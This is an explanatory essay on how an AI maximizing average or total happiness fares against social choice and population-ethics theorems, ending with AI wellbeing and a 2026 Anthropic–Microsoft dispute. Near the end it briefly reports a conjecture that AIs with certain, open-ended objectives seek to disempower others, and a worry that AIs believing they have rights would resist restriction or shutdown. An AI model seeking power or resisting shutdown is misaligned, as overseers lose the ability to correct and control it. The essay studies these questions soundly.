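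Majority voting, for example, can produce a circular ranking. Suppose Ana ranks the city first, then the country, then the coast. Ben's order is country, coast, city, and Chloe's is coast, city, country. The city beats the country two to one, the country beats the coast, and the coast beats the city. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a person's ranking, avoids circular rankings but breaks independence. A voter can sometimes make her favourite win by moving its closest rival to the bottom of her list.

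The independence condition also explains Sen's 1970 result that cardinal scores don't help unless we can compare people. Suppose Dev rates the city 3 and the country 4. Under independence, the AI can use only those two of his scores to rank the two places. Without comparisons between people, the zero and the unit of his scale are arbitrary, so 3 and 4 contain the same information as 3 and 10, or 0 and 100. The AI can learn only which place he prefers, so his scores give it no more information than a ranking would.

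If we can compare people's levels of happiness, or their gains and losses, we avoid the theorem, but we still can't use every rule. Roberts (2006) finds that even when both levels and differences are comparable, the possible rules must ignore a range of distributional issues. One reason is that some rules also need a meaningful zero. The square-root rule, like the product, switches from R to P if the scale runs from 11 to 20.

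We can also escape the theorem by limiting which rankings people may have. Say three bears are choosing a temperature for their shared porridge, and each likes it less the further it is from that bear's own favourite. Majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking, with the middle bear's favourite at the top. But as Sen points out, this rarely helps with questions of distribution. When three people divide a cake and each wants as much as possible, two of them will always prefer some other division that gives them part of the third person's share, and they can outvote that person to get it.

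### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

None of this explains why an AI should add scores up. Bentham and Mill took adding for granted, and Harsanyi supplied the missing argument in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present it with three premises:

1. What is good for each person follows expected utility theory. This means we can give every outcome a number for that person, called its utility, so that one gamble is better for them than another whenever its probability-weighted average utility is higher.
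2. What is good overall also follows expected utility theory.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of people's utilities:

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

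The utilities come from gambles, as Eva's numbers did, with 0 for a person's worst outcome and 1 for their best.

Two people are enough to show why the theorem holds. Write V(a, d) for the overall value of an outcome that gives Ana utility a and Dev utility d, and set V(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First coin | Ana gets a, Dev gets d | Both get 0 |
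| Second coin | Ana gets a, Dev gets 0 | Ana gets 0, Dev gets d |

With either coin, Ana has an even chance of a and Dev has an even chance of d. The coins are equally good for each of them, so by the third premise they are equally good overall. By the second premise, the value of a toss is the average value of its two results:

½V(a, d) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, d)

Since V(0, 0) is 0, this simplifies to V(a, d) = V(a, 0) + V(0, d). Ana's part and Dev's part just add together.

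By the definition of utility, getting a for certain is as good for Ana as a probability a of her best outcome, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Dev. If we call V(1, 0) Ana's weight, w₁, and V(0, 1) Dev's weight, w₂, then

V(a, d) = w₁a + w₂d

The coins also show what is wrong with maximin if happiness scores are utilities. Suppose the first coin gives Ana and Dev 7 each on heads and 1 each on tails. The second gives one of them 8 and the other 2, depending on how it lands. Each of them has better prospects with the second coin, an even chance of 8 or 2 instead of 7 or 1. But the expected lowest score is 4 with the first coin and only 2 with the second, so an AI maximizing it would choose the coin that is worse for both. An AI maximizing the expected product would also choose the first coin, because its expected product is 25 and the second coin's is 16. An egalitarian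 might accept this because the first coin guarantees that Ana and Dev end up equal, but Harsanyi's third premise rules that out.

The theorem gives people equal weights only if designers add the premise that swapping two people's levels of wellbeing makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This premise requires comparing wellbeing between people. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* describes the theorem's reasoning as beyond doubt but its premises as very much open to debate.

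### Whether utility measures wellbeing

Harsanyi's theorem adds utilities, which are inferred from preferences between gambles, whereas the average-happiness objective adds happiness scores, which usually come from surveys. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that utility may not measure wellbeing. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. A guaranteed wellbeing of 4 is then as good for Dev as an even chance of 1 or 9, because √4 is 2 and the average of √1 and √9 is also 2. In that case, adding utilities means adding the square roots of people's wellbeing, so the AI should choose R, and the theorem supports prioritarianism.

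Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links our attitude toward inequality to our attitude toward risk. Averaging wellbeing is right only if each person's good is risk-neutral, meaning that gambles with the same average wellbeing are equally good for them. An even chance of 8 or 0 would then be just as good for someone as a certain wellbeing of 4. John Broome, who calls this claim Bernoulli's hypothesis, admits that it looks implausible at first.

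Broome replies that amounts of wellbeing may not exist until we define them. If someone says that one box is twice the size of another, they could mean twice the height or twice the volume. Similarly, we may know that one life is better than another without there being any fact about how much better. We can use gambles to define the amounts, and utility then measures wellbeing by definition. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, takes a similar view and calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". Harsanyi couldn't see the point of adding people's utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them welfare.

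In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) doesn't find Broome's argument convincing, though he grants that Broome identified a feature of expected utility theory that Sen and Weymark himself had overlooked. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead add assumptions to the theorem so that its conclusion really is utilitarian.

Broome's reply is reasonable as a defence of utilitarianism, but it doesn't help an AI that averages survey answers. If gambles define amounts of wellbeing, the AI has to learn how people's good responds to risk, which questions about life satisfaction don't measure. People may space the numbers on a survey scale evenly according to how satisfied they feel, yet think a fall from 4 to 0 would do them much more harm than a rise from 4 to 8 would do them good. Harsanyi's theorem supports averaging their answers only if equal differences in the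 answers represent equal differences in utility.

### Diamond's lottery

Two equally ill patients need the same kidney, which would raise either patient's wellbeing from 2 to 8. Whoever gets it, the average is 5. An AI maximizing the average therefore has no reason to toss a coin, and if one patient stood to gain a hundredth of a point more, it would give him the kidney. Many people think a coin toss would be fairer. The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this in 1967 to attack Harsanyi's second premise, because under expected utility theory a toss between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either of them.

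Harsanyi doubted that tossing a coin between the two patients adds anything, because he argued that the accidents of birth had already given everyone an equal chance of being either one. But no such lottery ever took place, so his argument is unlikely to comfort the patient who loses.

Broome's answer is better. He suggests that losing a fair lottery and being passed over without a chance are different outcomes, and that the second is worse for the patient. Described this way, the toss leads to better results, so expected utility theory can recommend it. But the AI's scores then have to include the unfairness, which a survey can miss, because a patient who never finds out that there was no lottery will give the same answer as if there had been one.

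Anyone who holds Diamond's view also has to explain when to stop tossing. Once a patient has won the toss, the AI can either give him the kidney or toss again. If tossing again is always better, nobody ever gets a transplant. The natural reason to stop is that the other patient has already had his chance. That makes the history of the decision part of the outcome, much as Broome suggests.

### When people disagree about the facts

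Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose Ana and Dev both have a score of 6 and can bet on the weather. If it rains, Ana's score rises to 8 and Dev's falls to 3, and if it stays dry, the reverse happens. Ana is 90% sure it will rain and Dev is 90% sure it will stay dry, so each expects a score of 7.5 and wants to bet. But the average will be 5.5 whatever the weather, down from 6. An AI maximizing the average would stop them from betting, even though both want to.

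The economist Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that when people differ in both their beliefs and their preferences, a planner who follows expected utility theory usually can't respect every preference they all share unless the planner adopts one person's view.

In 2018, Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell worked out how an AI can serve two such people so that no other policy looks better to both of them. As evidence comes in, the AI has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what actually happened. If Ana and Dev start with equal weights and it rains, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1, so from then on one of Ana's points counts as much as nine of Dev's. Both would have agreed to this rule in advance, because each expected to be right.

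This is far from counting everyone equally. A defender of the average can instead drop the requirement that the AI respect preferences based on mistaken beliefs. Greaves cites Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's argument that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. This seems right for the weather, where the AI probably has the better forecast. But an AI could then override everyone at once, and they would have to trust its predictions.

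### Where the money goes

To maximize average happiness, an AI sends resources wherever they produce the most of it. Sen points out what this does to someone whose disability makes them less able to turn income into enjoyment. Suppose Femi and Grace have £20,000 to share. Femi's happiness score is twice the square root of his money in thousands of pounds. Because of a disability, Grace's score is just the square root of hers. Each rule divides the money differently:

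| What the AI maximizes | Femi's money | Grace's money | Femi's score | Grace's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | £16,000 | £4,000 | 8 | 2 |
| Sum of square roots | £12,300 | £7,700 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Product | £10,000 | £10,000 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Lowest score | £4,000 | £16,000 | 4 | 4 |

An AI that maximizes the average score gives Femi £16,000 and Grace £4,000, because at that split another £1,000 would add about a quarter of a point to either score. Grace gets a fifth of the money because she starts with a disadvantage. Even the prioritarian rule gives Femi more than Grace, since the extra weight it gives her doesn't fully make up for how little happiness she gets from each pound.

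Utilitarians reply that in real life, people differ much more in how much money they have than in how well they can enjoy it. By the Treasury's WELLBY estimate, an extra £1,000 a year raises life satisfaction by about 0.19 points for someone who earns £10,000, and by about 0.02 for someone who earns £100,000. The richer person would have to be nearly ten times as good at turning money into happiness before the AI favoured them. Many disabilities also make some purchases unusually valuable, such as a wheelchair for someone who can't leave the house without one. An AI that maximized the average would often pay for these things first.

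This is a good reply to the charge that averaging usually favours the rich, but it doesn't address Sen's example of someone who gets less wellbeing from every kind of spending. Maximising the average would still give her a smaller share.

### The utility monster

Robert Nozick described an extreme case of the same problem in 1974. He imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more happiness from whatever it takes than other people lose by giving it up. An AI that maximizes average happiness would have to let the monster take everything.

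Diminishing returns offer some protection. If everyone's happiness rises with the square root of their resources, each person's share is proportional to the square of their efficiency at turning resources into happiness. Someone 100 times as efficient as an ordinary person would get as much as 10,000 ordinary people, which would hardly matter among eight billion, but someone 100,000 times as efficient would get as much as ten billion people, more than half of everything.

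Derek Parfit objected that we can't imagine such a creature's life even dimly, because it would have to be millions of times more worth living than ours. Our intuitions about the case may therefore be unreliable, although digital minds could one day make it less hypothetical. A happiness scale that stops at 10 also rules out the monster, since nobody can gain more than 10 points, but if the monster did feel that much happiness, the scale would fail to record it.

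Maximin has the opposite problem, because almost everything can go to whoever is hardest to help. If money gave Grace only a tenth as much happiness as it gives Femi, an AI maximizing the lowest score would give Grace 99% of the £20,000. Both would end up with scores below 1.

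## Who is counted: births, deaths, animals and digital minds

Every rule so far compares outcomes for the same people. A powerful AI would affect how many people are born and how long they live, so n, the number of people counted, would depend on its actions. Maximizing the average and maximizing the total can then lead to different choices.

Suppose the scores of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev are amounts of wellbeing, and 0 is the neutral level. All four have good lives, and anyone with a negative score has a life that is bad for them.

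| Change | Total | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| Remove Dev, who has 3 | 21 | 3 | 7 |
| Add one person at 5 | 29 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Add one person at −10 | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Add 17 people at 2 | 58 | 21 | 2.76 |

Removing Dev raises the average to 7. To reach the same average by helping him instead, the AI would have to raise his wellbeing from 3 to 7. Once Dev is gone, Chloe is below the average, and removing her raises it to 7.5. Ben is then below the average, so the AI removes him too, and only Ana remains, at 8.

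Adding someone at 5 lowers the average, even though the new person has a good life and nobody else loses anything. If the AI had to choose between the last two rows, it would create one person in torment rather than 17 people with modest but good lives. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2000) uses the term "sadistic conclusion" for the implication that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. In a population of billions with the same average, the AI would prefer creating the tormented person to creating as few as five people at 2.

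Averaging also goes wrong when everyone is miserable. Arrhenius quotes Derek Parfit's case in which tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing, but truthfully promise that any new children will suffer slightly less. If four people each have a happiness of −10, adding four children at −9 raises the average to −9.5, so the births would count as an improvement under the AI's objective.

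### Counting whole lives

Defenders of averaging have a good reply to the objection about killing. They average the lifetime wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so a person who dies still counts. Suppose Dev's 3 is his lifetime total, and the AI kills him when he has had half of that wellbeing. His score falls to 1.5 and the average falls from 6 to 5.625, so the AI has no reason to kill him.

This works only if the AI adds up the good in each life. If it used each person's average over the years they lived, it could still gain by killing. If Chloe spends 60 years at a happiness of 7 and then 20 years at 3, her average is 6. If she died at 60, it would be 7.

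Even with lifetime totals, the AI has a reason to prevent births. If Dev had never been born, the average across everyone who ever lives would be 7. Preventing the birth of any child whose life would be good but below average would also raise the average, unless the child would make other people happy enough to compensate. A child at 5 would have to add at least 1 point to the combined wellbeing of the other four. The AI could discourage such births by, for example, making childcare expensive in poorer towns.

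### Egyptians and other distant lives

Suppose N people already have an average wellbeing of b, and the AI can add n people at level w. The new average is (Nb + nw) / (N + n). Subtracting b gives the change:

n(w − b) / (N + n)

With N = 4, b = 6, n = 1 and w = 5, this equals −1/5, which is the fall from 6 to 5.8 in the table. Whether the average rises or falls depends only on whether w is above or below b, and b includes people the decision doesn't affect.

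If the AI averages happiness over everyone who has ever lived, most of the people it counts are dead. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. If their happiness averaged 4, a child with a happiness of 5 would raise the average, but if archaeologists discovered that past people were much happier than we thought and the true average was 5.5, the same child would lower it. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, because a couple deciding whether to have a baby would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

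In 2023 Kalle Grill tried to avoid the objection by averaging happiness within each generation and adding the averages. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears reply in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that this avoids only the most literal form of the objection, because the value of a new life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant, such as those of strangers born in the same generation. An AI could also raise the sum by changing when people are born. If one generation has two people with happiness levels of 8 and 4, and the next has two people at 2, the averages are 6 and 2, which add up to 8. If the person at 4 is instead born into the second generation, the averages are 8 and about 2.7. The sum rises to about 10.7 although nobody is better off, and it would still rise if everyone also lost half a point.

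### A tiny chance of being alone

Averaging has another odd effect when the AI doesn't know how many others there are. Christian Tarsney argues in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* that someone who maximizes the expected average should act almost entirely selfishly, because they can't quite rule out solipsism, the hypothesis that they are the only being that exists.

In Tarsney's example, Ava thinks there is a one in a billion chance that solipsism is true, and that if it is false, 10¹⁸ beings have wellbeing. She can take one point of wellbeing for herself or give 1,000 points each to 1,000 others. The figure of 10¹⁸ is conservative if past animals count, since 100 billion mammals alive at any time for 66 million years, each living about a year, already makes 6.6 × 10¹⁸.

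| Ava's choice | Gain in the average if others exist | Gain if only Ava exists | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for herself | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| A million points for others | 10⁻¹² | 0 | about 10⁻¹² |

The selfish choice has a thousand times the expected value, even though it almost certainly does one-millionth as much good. If no one else exists, Ava's happiness is the average, and her choice would affect that average enough to outweigh how unlikely it is that she is alone.

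Tarsney argues that one in a billion is not too high a probability to give solipsism. He reasons that nobody should be more than 90% sure that their ordinary picture of reality is basically right, or more than 90% sure that, if it is wrong, the truth is something nobody has thought of. That leaves at least 1% for the alternatives people have thought of, and there aren't millions of those as plausible as solipsism.

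The conclusion depends heavily on who else counts. If Ava averages only over the eight billion people alive now, helping the thousand strangers is easily the better choice. She would still give her own interests about nine times as much weight as anyone else's.

An AI that doesn't count itself wouldn't become selfish in this way, but it would make a more general version of the same mistake. Tarsney imagines someone who is 99% sure that the universe will eventually contain at least 10⁵⁰ beings with wellbeing, but thinks there is a 1% chance it will contain only 10²⁰. A point of wellbeing changes the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller universe. After allowing for the odds, it still matters 10²⁸ times as much there, so an AI reasoning this way would plan almost entirely for the smaller universe, despite giving it only a 1% chance. Ignoring very small probabilities wouldn't help, because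 1% is too large to ignore.

*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a forum post, appeals instead to the self-indication assumption, which treats your own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to the number of observers. This makes solipsism less likely by about the same factor by which its stakes are larger, so the two cancel out. But the assumption is controversial, partly because anyone who accepts it should be nearly certain, without looking, that the universe is enormous.

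Another possible fix is to divide the expected total by the expected number of people. Tarsney shows with a coin toss why this fails:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected total ÷ expected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 190 ÷ 10 = 19 |
| Second option | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 120 ÷ 10 = 12 |

The second option has the higher average whichever way the coin lands, but the AI would choose the first.

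### The total view

An AI that maximizes total wellbeing avoids all these problems. Adding someone at level w changes the total by w, regardless of who else exists. The AI would favor adding Dev and the child at 5, and would never choose the life at −10 over the 17 good ones.

An AI that maximizes total happiness would prefer a large enough population of barely happy people to a smaller, very happy one. Ten billion people with a happiness level of 8 have a total of 80 billion, and any population of more than 800 billion people at 0.1 has a higher total. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion: however happy a population is, some much larger one is better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He pictured lives of potatoes and Muzak. Arrhenius notes that, for anyone who counts animals, the larger population could be sheep.

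The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains how a natural judgment about pregnancy leads to the total view. If a pregnant woman can take a treatment that will give her child a better life, she should take it. Most people think a woman should also delay conceiving if that means her child will have a better life, even though it will be a different child. Parfit concluded that who the child is makes no difference. The simplest rule with that result is the total view, on which we should produce as much as possible of whatever makes life worth living.

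Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, adds a very repugnant conclusion. Ten billion lives of torment at −10 subtract 100 billion points from the total. The AI would still rank a world with those lives above the world of ten billion happy people if it also contained more than 1.8 trillion people at 0.1.

Researchers disagree about how much this counts against the total view. In 2021, 29 of them, including John Broome and Yew-Kwang Ng, agreed in a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues), that a theory can be adequate even if it leads to the repugnant conclusion, and that its other properties may matter more. They took no position on whether the conclusion is true, and their reasons differed. Some signatories think the intuition against it is unreliable, because nobody can picture a trillion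 people and readers may imagine a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. Parfit himself wrote late in life that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible.

Some of the signatories also argue that averaging doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a vast background population has an average happiness of −1, perhaps because most animals that ever lived had short and painful lives. Each added person then counts for their own happiness minus that average. A million people at 9 count for 10 points each, or 10 million in total, while ten million people at 0.1 count for 1.1 points each, or 11 million. An AI maximizing the average would therefore choose the ten million drab lives.

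The statement contains no new argument, but its modest claim is right. Every rule for comparing populations of different sizes has some implication that looks terrible, so one such implication isn't enough to reject a rule.

### Critical levels and compromises

On a critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above a critical level, which is set higher than neutral. The AI subtracts the critical level from each person's wellbeing and adds up the results. If the critical level is 4, a new person at 5 adds 1 to the total, and a new person at 3 subtracts 1. A population of people at 0.1 has a negative value however large it is, so the AI wouldn't create it.

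Parfit (2016) points out that this view still implies a weaker form of the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people at 8 total 40 billion points above the bar, and more than 400 billion people at 4.1 would total more. This version is easier to accept because a life at 4.1 is reasonably good.

But the sadistic conclusion returns, because a life at −10 subtracts 14 points while eight lives at 2 subtract 16, so the AI would choose to add the tormented life. Subramanian argues in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics* that this is a less serious threat to critical-level views than it appears. A defender can consistently say that lives below the bar are regrettable additions and that many small regrets can outweigh a large one, though this would be hard to say to the person at −10.

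In a large population, maximizing average happiness works almost exactly like a critical-level view, under which adding a life is an improvement only if its happiness exceeds a set level. Here that level is the current average, so it rises as people become happier, and lives that were once good enough to add no longer are. A fixed critical level at least avoids this.

Ng explored a compromise that behaves like the total for small populations and like the average for large ones. It multiplies average wellbeing by a number that grows ever more slowly as people are added. Arrhenius's example starts with one person at 100, and the first person adds 1 to the multiplier, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on. Adding two people at 1 gives an average of 34 and a multiplier of 2.71, for a score of about 92. Adding one person at −1 gives an average of 49.5 and a multiplier of 1.9, for a score of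 about 94, so an AI maximizing this score would add the unhappy person instead of the two whose wellbeing is positive.

In 2005, Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proved a general result that explains these failures. According to *Revisiting Variable-Value Population Principles*, they showed that under a mild technical condition, any rule that ranks outcomes by total wellbeing when the number of people is fixed must lead to either the repugnant or the sadistic conclusion. Average, total and critical-level views all rank fixed populations this way, so designers who accept Harsanyi's case for adding up wellbeing must choose between the two conclusions.

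### Counting only people who exist anyway

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. An AI could follow this approach by averaging over the people alive today and ignoring everybody else. It would have no reason to prevent the birth of a happy child or to fill the planet with people whose happiness is 0.1. This matches a common intuition that we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create happy people.

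The approach is too permissive about some births. Whichever child the waiting mother has, that child can't complain that the other child would have been happier. And if existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, the AI couldn't object to creating someone at −10. Most people who find the view attractive therefore add that creating miserable lives is bad, even though creating happy ones isn't good.

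Treating happy births as neutral also causes a logical problem. Suppose a world without a particular child is exactly as good as one where the child exists at a happiness level of 5, and exactly as good as one where the same child exists at a level of 8. The two worlds with the child must then be equally good, even though the child is better off at 8.

Parfit considered a more radical solution, denying that one outcome can be impersonally better than another. A world in which everyone suffered would then be no worse than a world of different people with very good lives. He called this another repugnant conclusion.

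An AI that counts only people alive today also has a practical problem, because almost all of them will be dead in a century. Until then, it would sacrifice any number of future people to benefit those alive now.

### A circle of four populations

No cleverer formula will satisfy all these intuitions, because they contradict each other. The simplest proof uses four conditions from Arrhenius's work. One of them requires that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose members have lives barely worth living. Say ten billion people at 8 is such a population, and make these changes to it:

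| | Population | Average | Why the change is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 billion at 8 | 8 | |
| Step 1 | 10 billion at 9 and 900 billion at 0.1 | about 0.198 | Everyone there already is better off, and the new people have lives worth living |
| Step 2 | 910 billion at 0.2 | 0.2 | Equality, and a higher total and average |
| Step 3 | 910 billion at 0.3 | 0.3 | Better for everyone |

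No step makes things worse, and the last makes them better, so 910 billion people at 0.3 must be better than the original ten billion. But we began by assuming that ten billion at 8 is at least as good as any population like that. These judgments contradict each other, so we have to reject at least one.

An AI that maximizes average happiness rejects step 1, because that step lowers the average from 8 to about 0.2, while one that maximizes total happiness accepts every step and rejects the starting assumption.

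Many philosophers would reject step 1 too, so Arrhenius's 2000 theorem doesn't rely on it. He proves that any complete ranking of populations that meets three modest conditions implies the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or the anti-egalitarian conclusion that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size whose average happiness is higher. One condition is that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off. Another rules out maximin by requiring that enough very happy lives can make up for one slightly bad life.

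Arrhenius's 2011 theorem applies even to people who accept the repugnant conclusion. He shows that no ranking satisfies five conditions together. The first is slightly stronger than avoiding the very repugnant conclusion. The second is a weakened ban on sadism, which requires only that there be some number of bad lives, at some level, that it is never better to add than good lives. The other three concern equality and priority.

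Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, offer governments some reassurance. The theorems use populations of unlimited size, and weaker versions of all the conditions can be satisfied at once when population size is limited. Climate policy probably won't involve a choice about 900 billion people. This is less reassuring about a powerful AI, which might be able to create that many minds on computers.

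### What the theorems mean for an AI's objective

An AI with a single score can't leave the circle unresolved, as philosophers can, because the score ranks every pair of outcomes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that designers shouldn't give an AI such a score for high-stakes decisions about people's lives. One of his examples is software that allocates doctors' time and so has to trade off how long people live, how well they live and whether they can have children.

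The same problem arises when an AI learns its objective from human feedback. People who judge each step in the table separately may approve all three and also prefer the starting population to the final one. An AI that turns their answers into a single ranking has to overrule at least one of those judgments.

Eckersley proposes building the uncertainty into the objective. One version lets the AI leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that it must leave at least two of the pairs in a circle of comparisons unranked. If it left only one unranked, the others would settle it by transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C).

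In the other version, the AI gives a probability to each judgment, such as 70% that A is better than B. Any consistent ranking contradicts at least one judgment in the circle, so their probabilities of being wrong must add up to at least 1. With n judgments, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being wrong. The table has four judgments, counting the one back to the start, so the AI must give at least one of them a 25% chance or more of being wrong.

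The AI still has to act. It could ask for supervision, look for a less controversial option or pick at random among the plausible ones, though Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful agents will almost always try to disempower others if their objectives are open-ended and certain, but mostly won't if their objectives are uncertain. The theorems don't prove this, and an AI that was unsure whether to create 900 billion people could still be quite sure that it should hold power.

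### Finding the neutral level

Ranking outcomes by total wellbeing requires a zero point that separates good lives from bad ones, but ranking them by average wellbeing doesn't. If we add 3 to the wellbeing of every actual and possible person, every average rises by 3 and the ranking by average stays the same. This is convenient for anyone working with survey data, but it also explains the sadistic conclusion, because an AI that ranks outcomes the same way wherever zero is can't give special weight to whether a life is good or bad.

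For an AI that maximizes total happiness, the level of life satisfaction that counts as zero affects which lives are worth creating. Suppose a child will grow up to report a life satisfaction of 3. The Treasury's calculation treated 1 as being as bad as death, so the child's life would add 2 points a year. With Frijters and Krekel's estimate of about 2, it would add about 1 point a year. If the neutral level were 5, the child's life would subtract 2 points a year, and the AI would try to prevent the birth.

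Neither figure was meant for this purpose, because both compare living on with dying. Someone may want to live on for their children's sake, or because they fear dying, even if their life is bad for them. So a life could be worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting.

Arrhenius defines a neutral life as one that goes as well as a life with nothing good or bad in it. Which lives count as neutral depends on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist would count a life of a few happy days as good, while someone who judges wellbeing by an objective list of goods might place it below neutral because it contained no friendship or achievement. Some signatories of the 2021 statement doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context.

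Better surveys would help only partly. If people's use of the scale shifts over time, as Prati and Senik's evidence suggests, the number that marks the neutral level shifts with it. Survey answers also can't separate the neutral level from a critical level. An AI with a neutral level of 2 and a critical level 2 points higher makes the same choices as one with a neutral level of 4 and no critical level. A neutral level that appears to be measured may therefore partly reflect a decision about which lives should exist.

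### Children and animals

If the objective counts only people who answer a survey, an AI has no reason to spare a baby pain except that it would upset the parents. Hardly anyone would object to counting babies too, with happiness scores estimated from their behaviour.

Animals are harder because there are so many of them. Tarsney's figures include about 100 billion wild mammals and at least ten trillion fish. If every fish counted as much as every person, people would have less than 0.1% of the weight in the average.

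If eight billion people had a happiness score of 6 and ten trillion fish with pleasant but simple lives had a score of 0.1, the average would be about 0.105. Raising every person to 10 would add only 0.003 to that average, while having no fish would raise it to 6. An AI maximizing the average would therefore have a much stronger reason to stop contented fish from breeding than to make people happier. Leaving fish out of the average avoids this, but would let the AI torture them whenever doing so helped people slightly.

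If the AI maximises total wellbeing, it would protect the fish, because they add a trillion points and the people add 48 billion. It would probably also favour the fish if the two competed for resources. Designers could give each fish a smaller weight, but its score of 0.1 is already meant to reflect how little wellbeing it has. A further discount would treat the same amount of wellbeing as less important because a fish has it.

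### AI systems with wellbeing

Some philosophers think AI systems may already belong in the count. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make this case for language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with files recording their observations, plans and goals. One of their examples comes from Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. One resident, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked them what they would like to do and changed its plans to fit their answers.

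On a popular theory, desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. The party planner seems to meet that test. If a desire theory of wellbeing is also correct, the planner is better off when the party goes well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this doesn't require consciousness, though they don't claim to have shown conclusively that any AI system has wellbeing.

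Someone who doubts this can accept that the agent has desires in a thin sense but deny that satisfying them is good for it. If the agent has no experiences, it is hard to see how a cancelled party could be bad for it. Other theories tie desire itself to feeling. On one of them, wanting a party means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen, so an agent that can't feel anything can't want a party. The disagreement depends mainly on whether the agent is conscious, which nobody has a test for.

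If digital minds have wellbeing, the choice of whom to count becomes extremely important. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have argued that such minds could multiply very quickly and might get far more wellbeing than people from the same resources, like Nozick's utility monster. An AI could also raise average wellbeing by copying a happy digital mind. With eight billion people at a wellbeing of 6 and 72 billion copies of a mind at 10, the average is 9.6, though no person is any happier. It is also unclear how to count digital minds, since the same program running on two computers could be one mind or two.

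### Anthropic and Microsoft

In 2026 two AI companies took opposite positions on whether to take such wellbeing seriously. In January, Anthropic published a constitution that it also uses to train its model Claude. In it, the company says it is uncertain whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, and calls the issue "live enough to warrant caution". According to *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026), the company prohibited such treatment of its models in October.

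Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks this is a dangerous mistake. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026), he states that AIs do not feel or suffer. He argues that consciousness probably depends on biology, since it seems to have evolved to help living things survive, and language models have no bodies to keep alive. He also accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning. The company trains Claude on a text that raises the possibility of an inner life, so he argues that Claude's uncertainty about the matter results from that training and "is not evidence of anything".

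The point about circularity is a good one, but it also applies to denials, since a model trained to deny having feelings would deny them whether it had any or not. The biological argument doesn't fully support Suleyman's conclusion, because he concedes that the science of consciousness isn't settled.

Suleyman's main worry is that an AI that believes it has rights may resist people who want to restrict it or switch it off. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that he has ruled out comparable measures at Microsoft during his tenure. That risk is a reason for developers to be careful about what they teach models about themselves, but it isn't evidence about whether the models have wellbeing. A company could study that question without training its models to expect rights.

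An AI told to maximize average happiness would need to know how many beings to average over, even while people disagreed about who counts. Suppose it assigned a 50% chance that each of a trillion digital minds counts as much as each of eight billion people. A one-point gain for a person raises the average by one part in 8 billion if only people count, and by one part in 1,008 billion if digital minds count too. A one-point gain for a digital mind raises the average by one part in 1,008 billion if digital minds count, and by nothing if they don't. Weighting the two cases equally, the AI would value the person's gain 127 times as much as the digital mind's. If it maximized total happiness instead, it would value the person's gain only twice as much.

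## When the score and the happiness come apart

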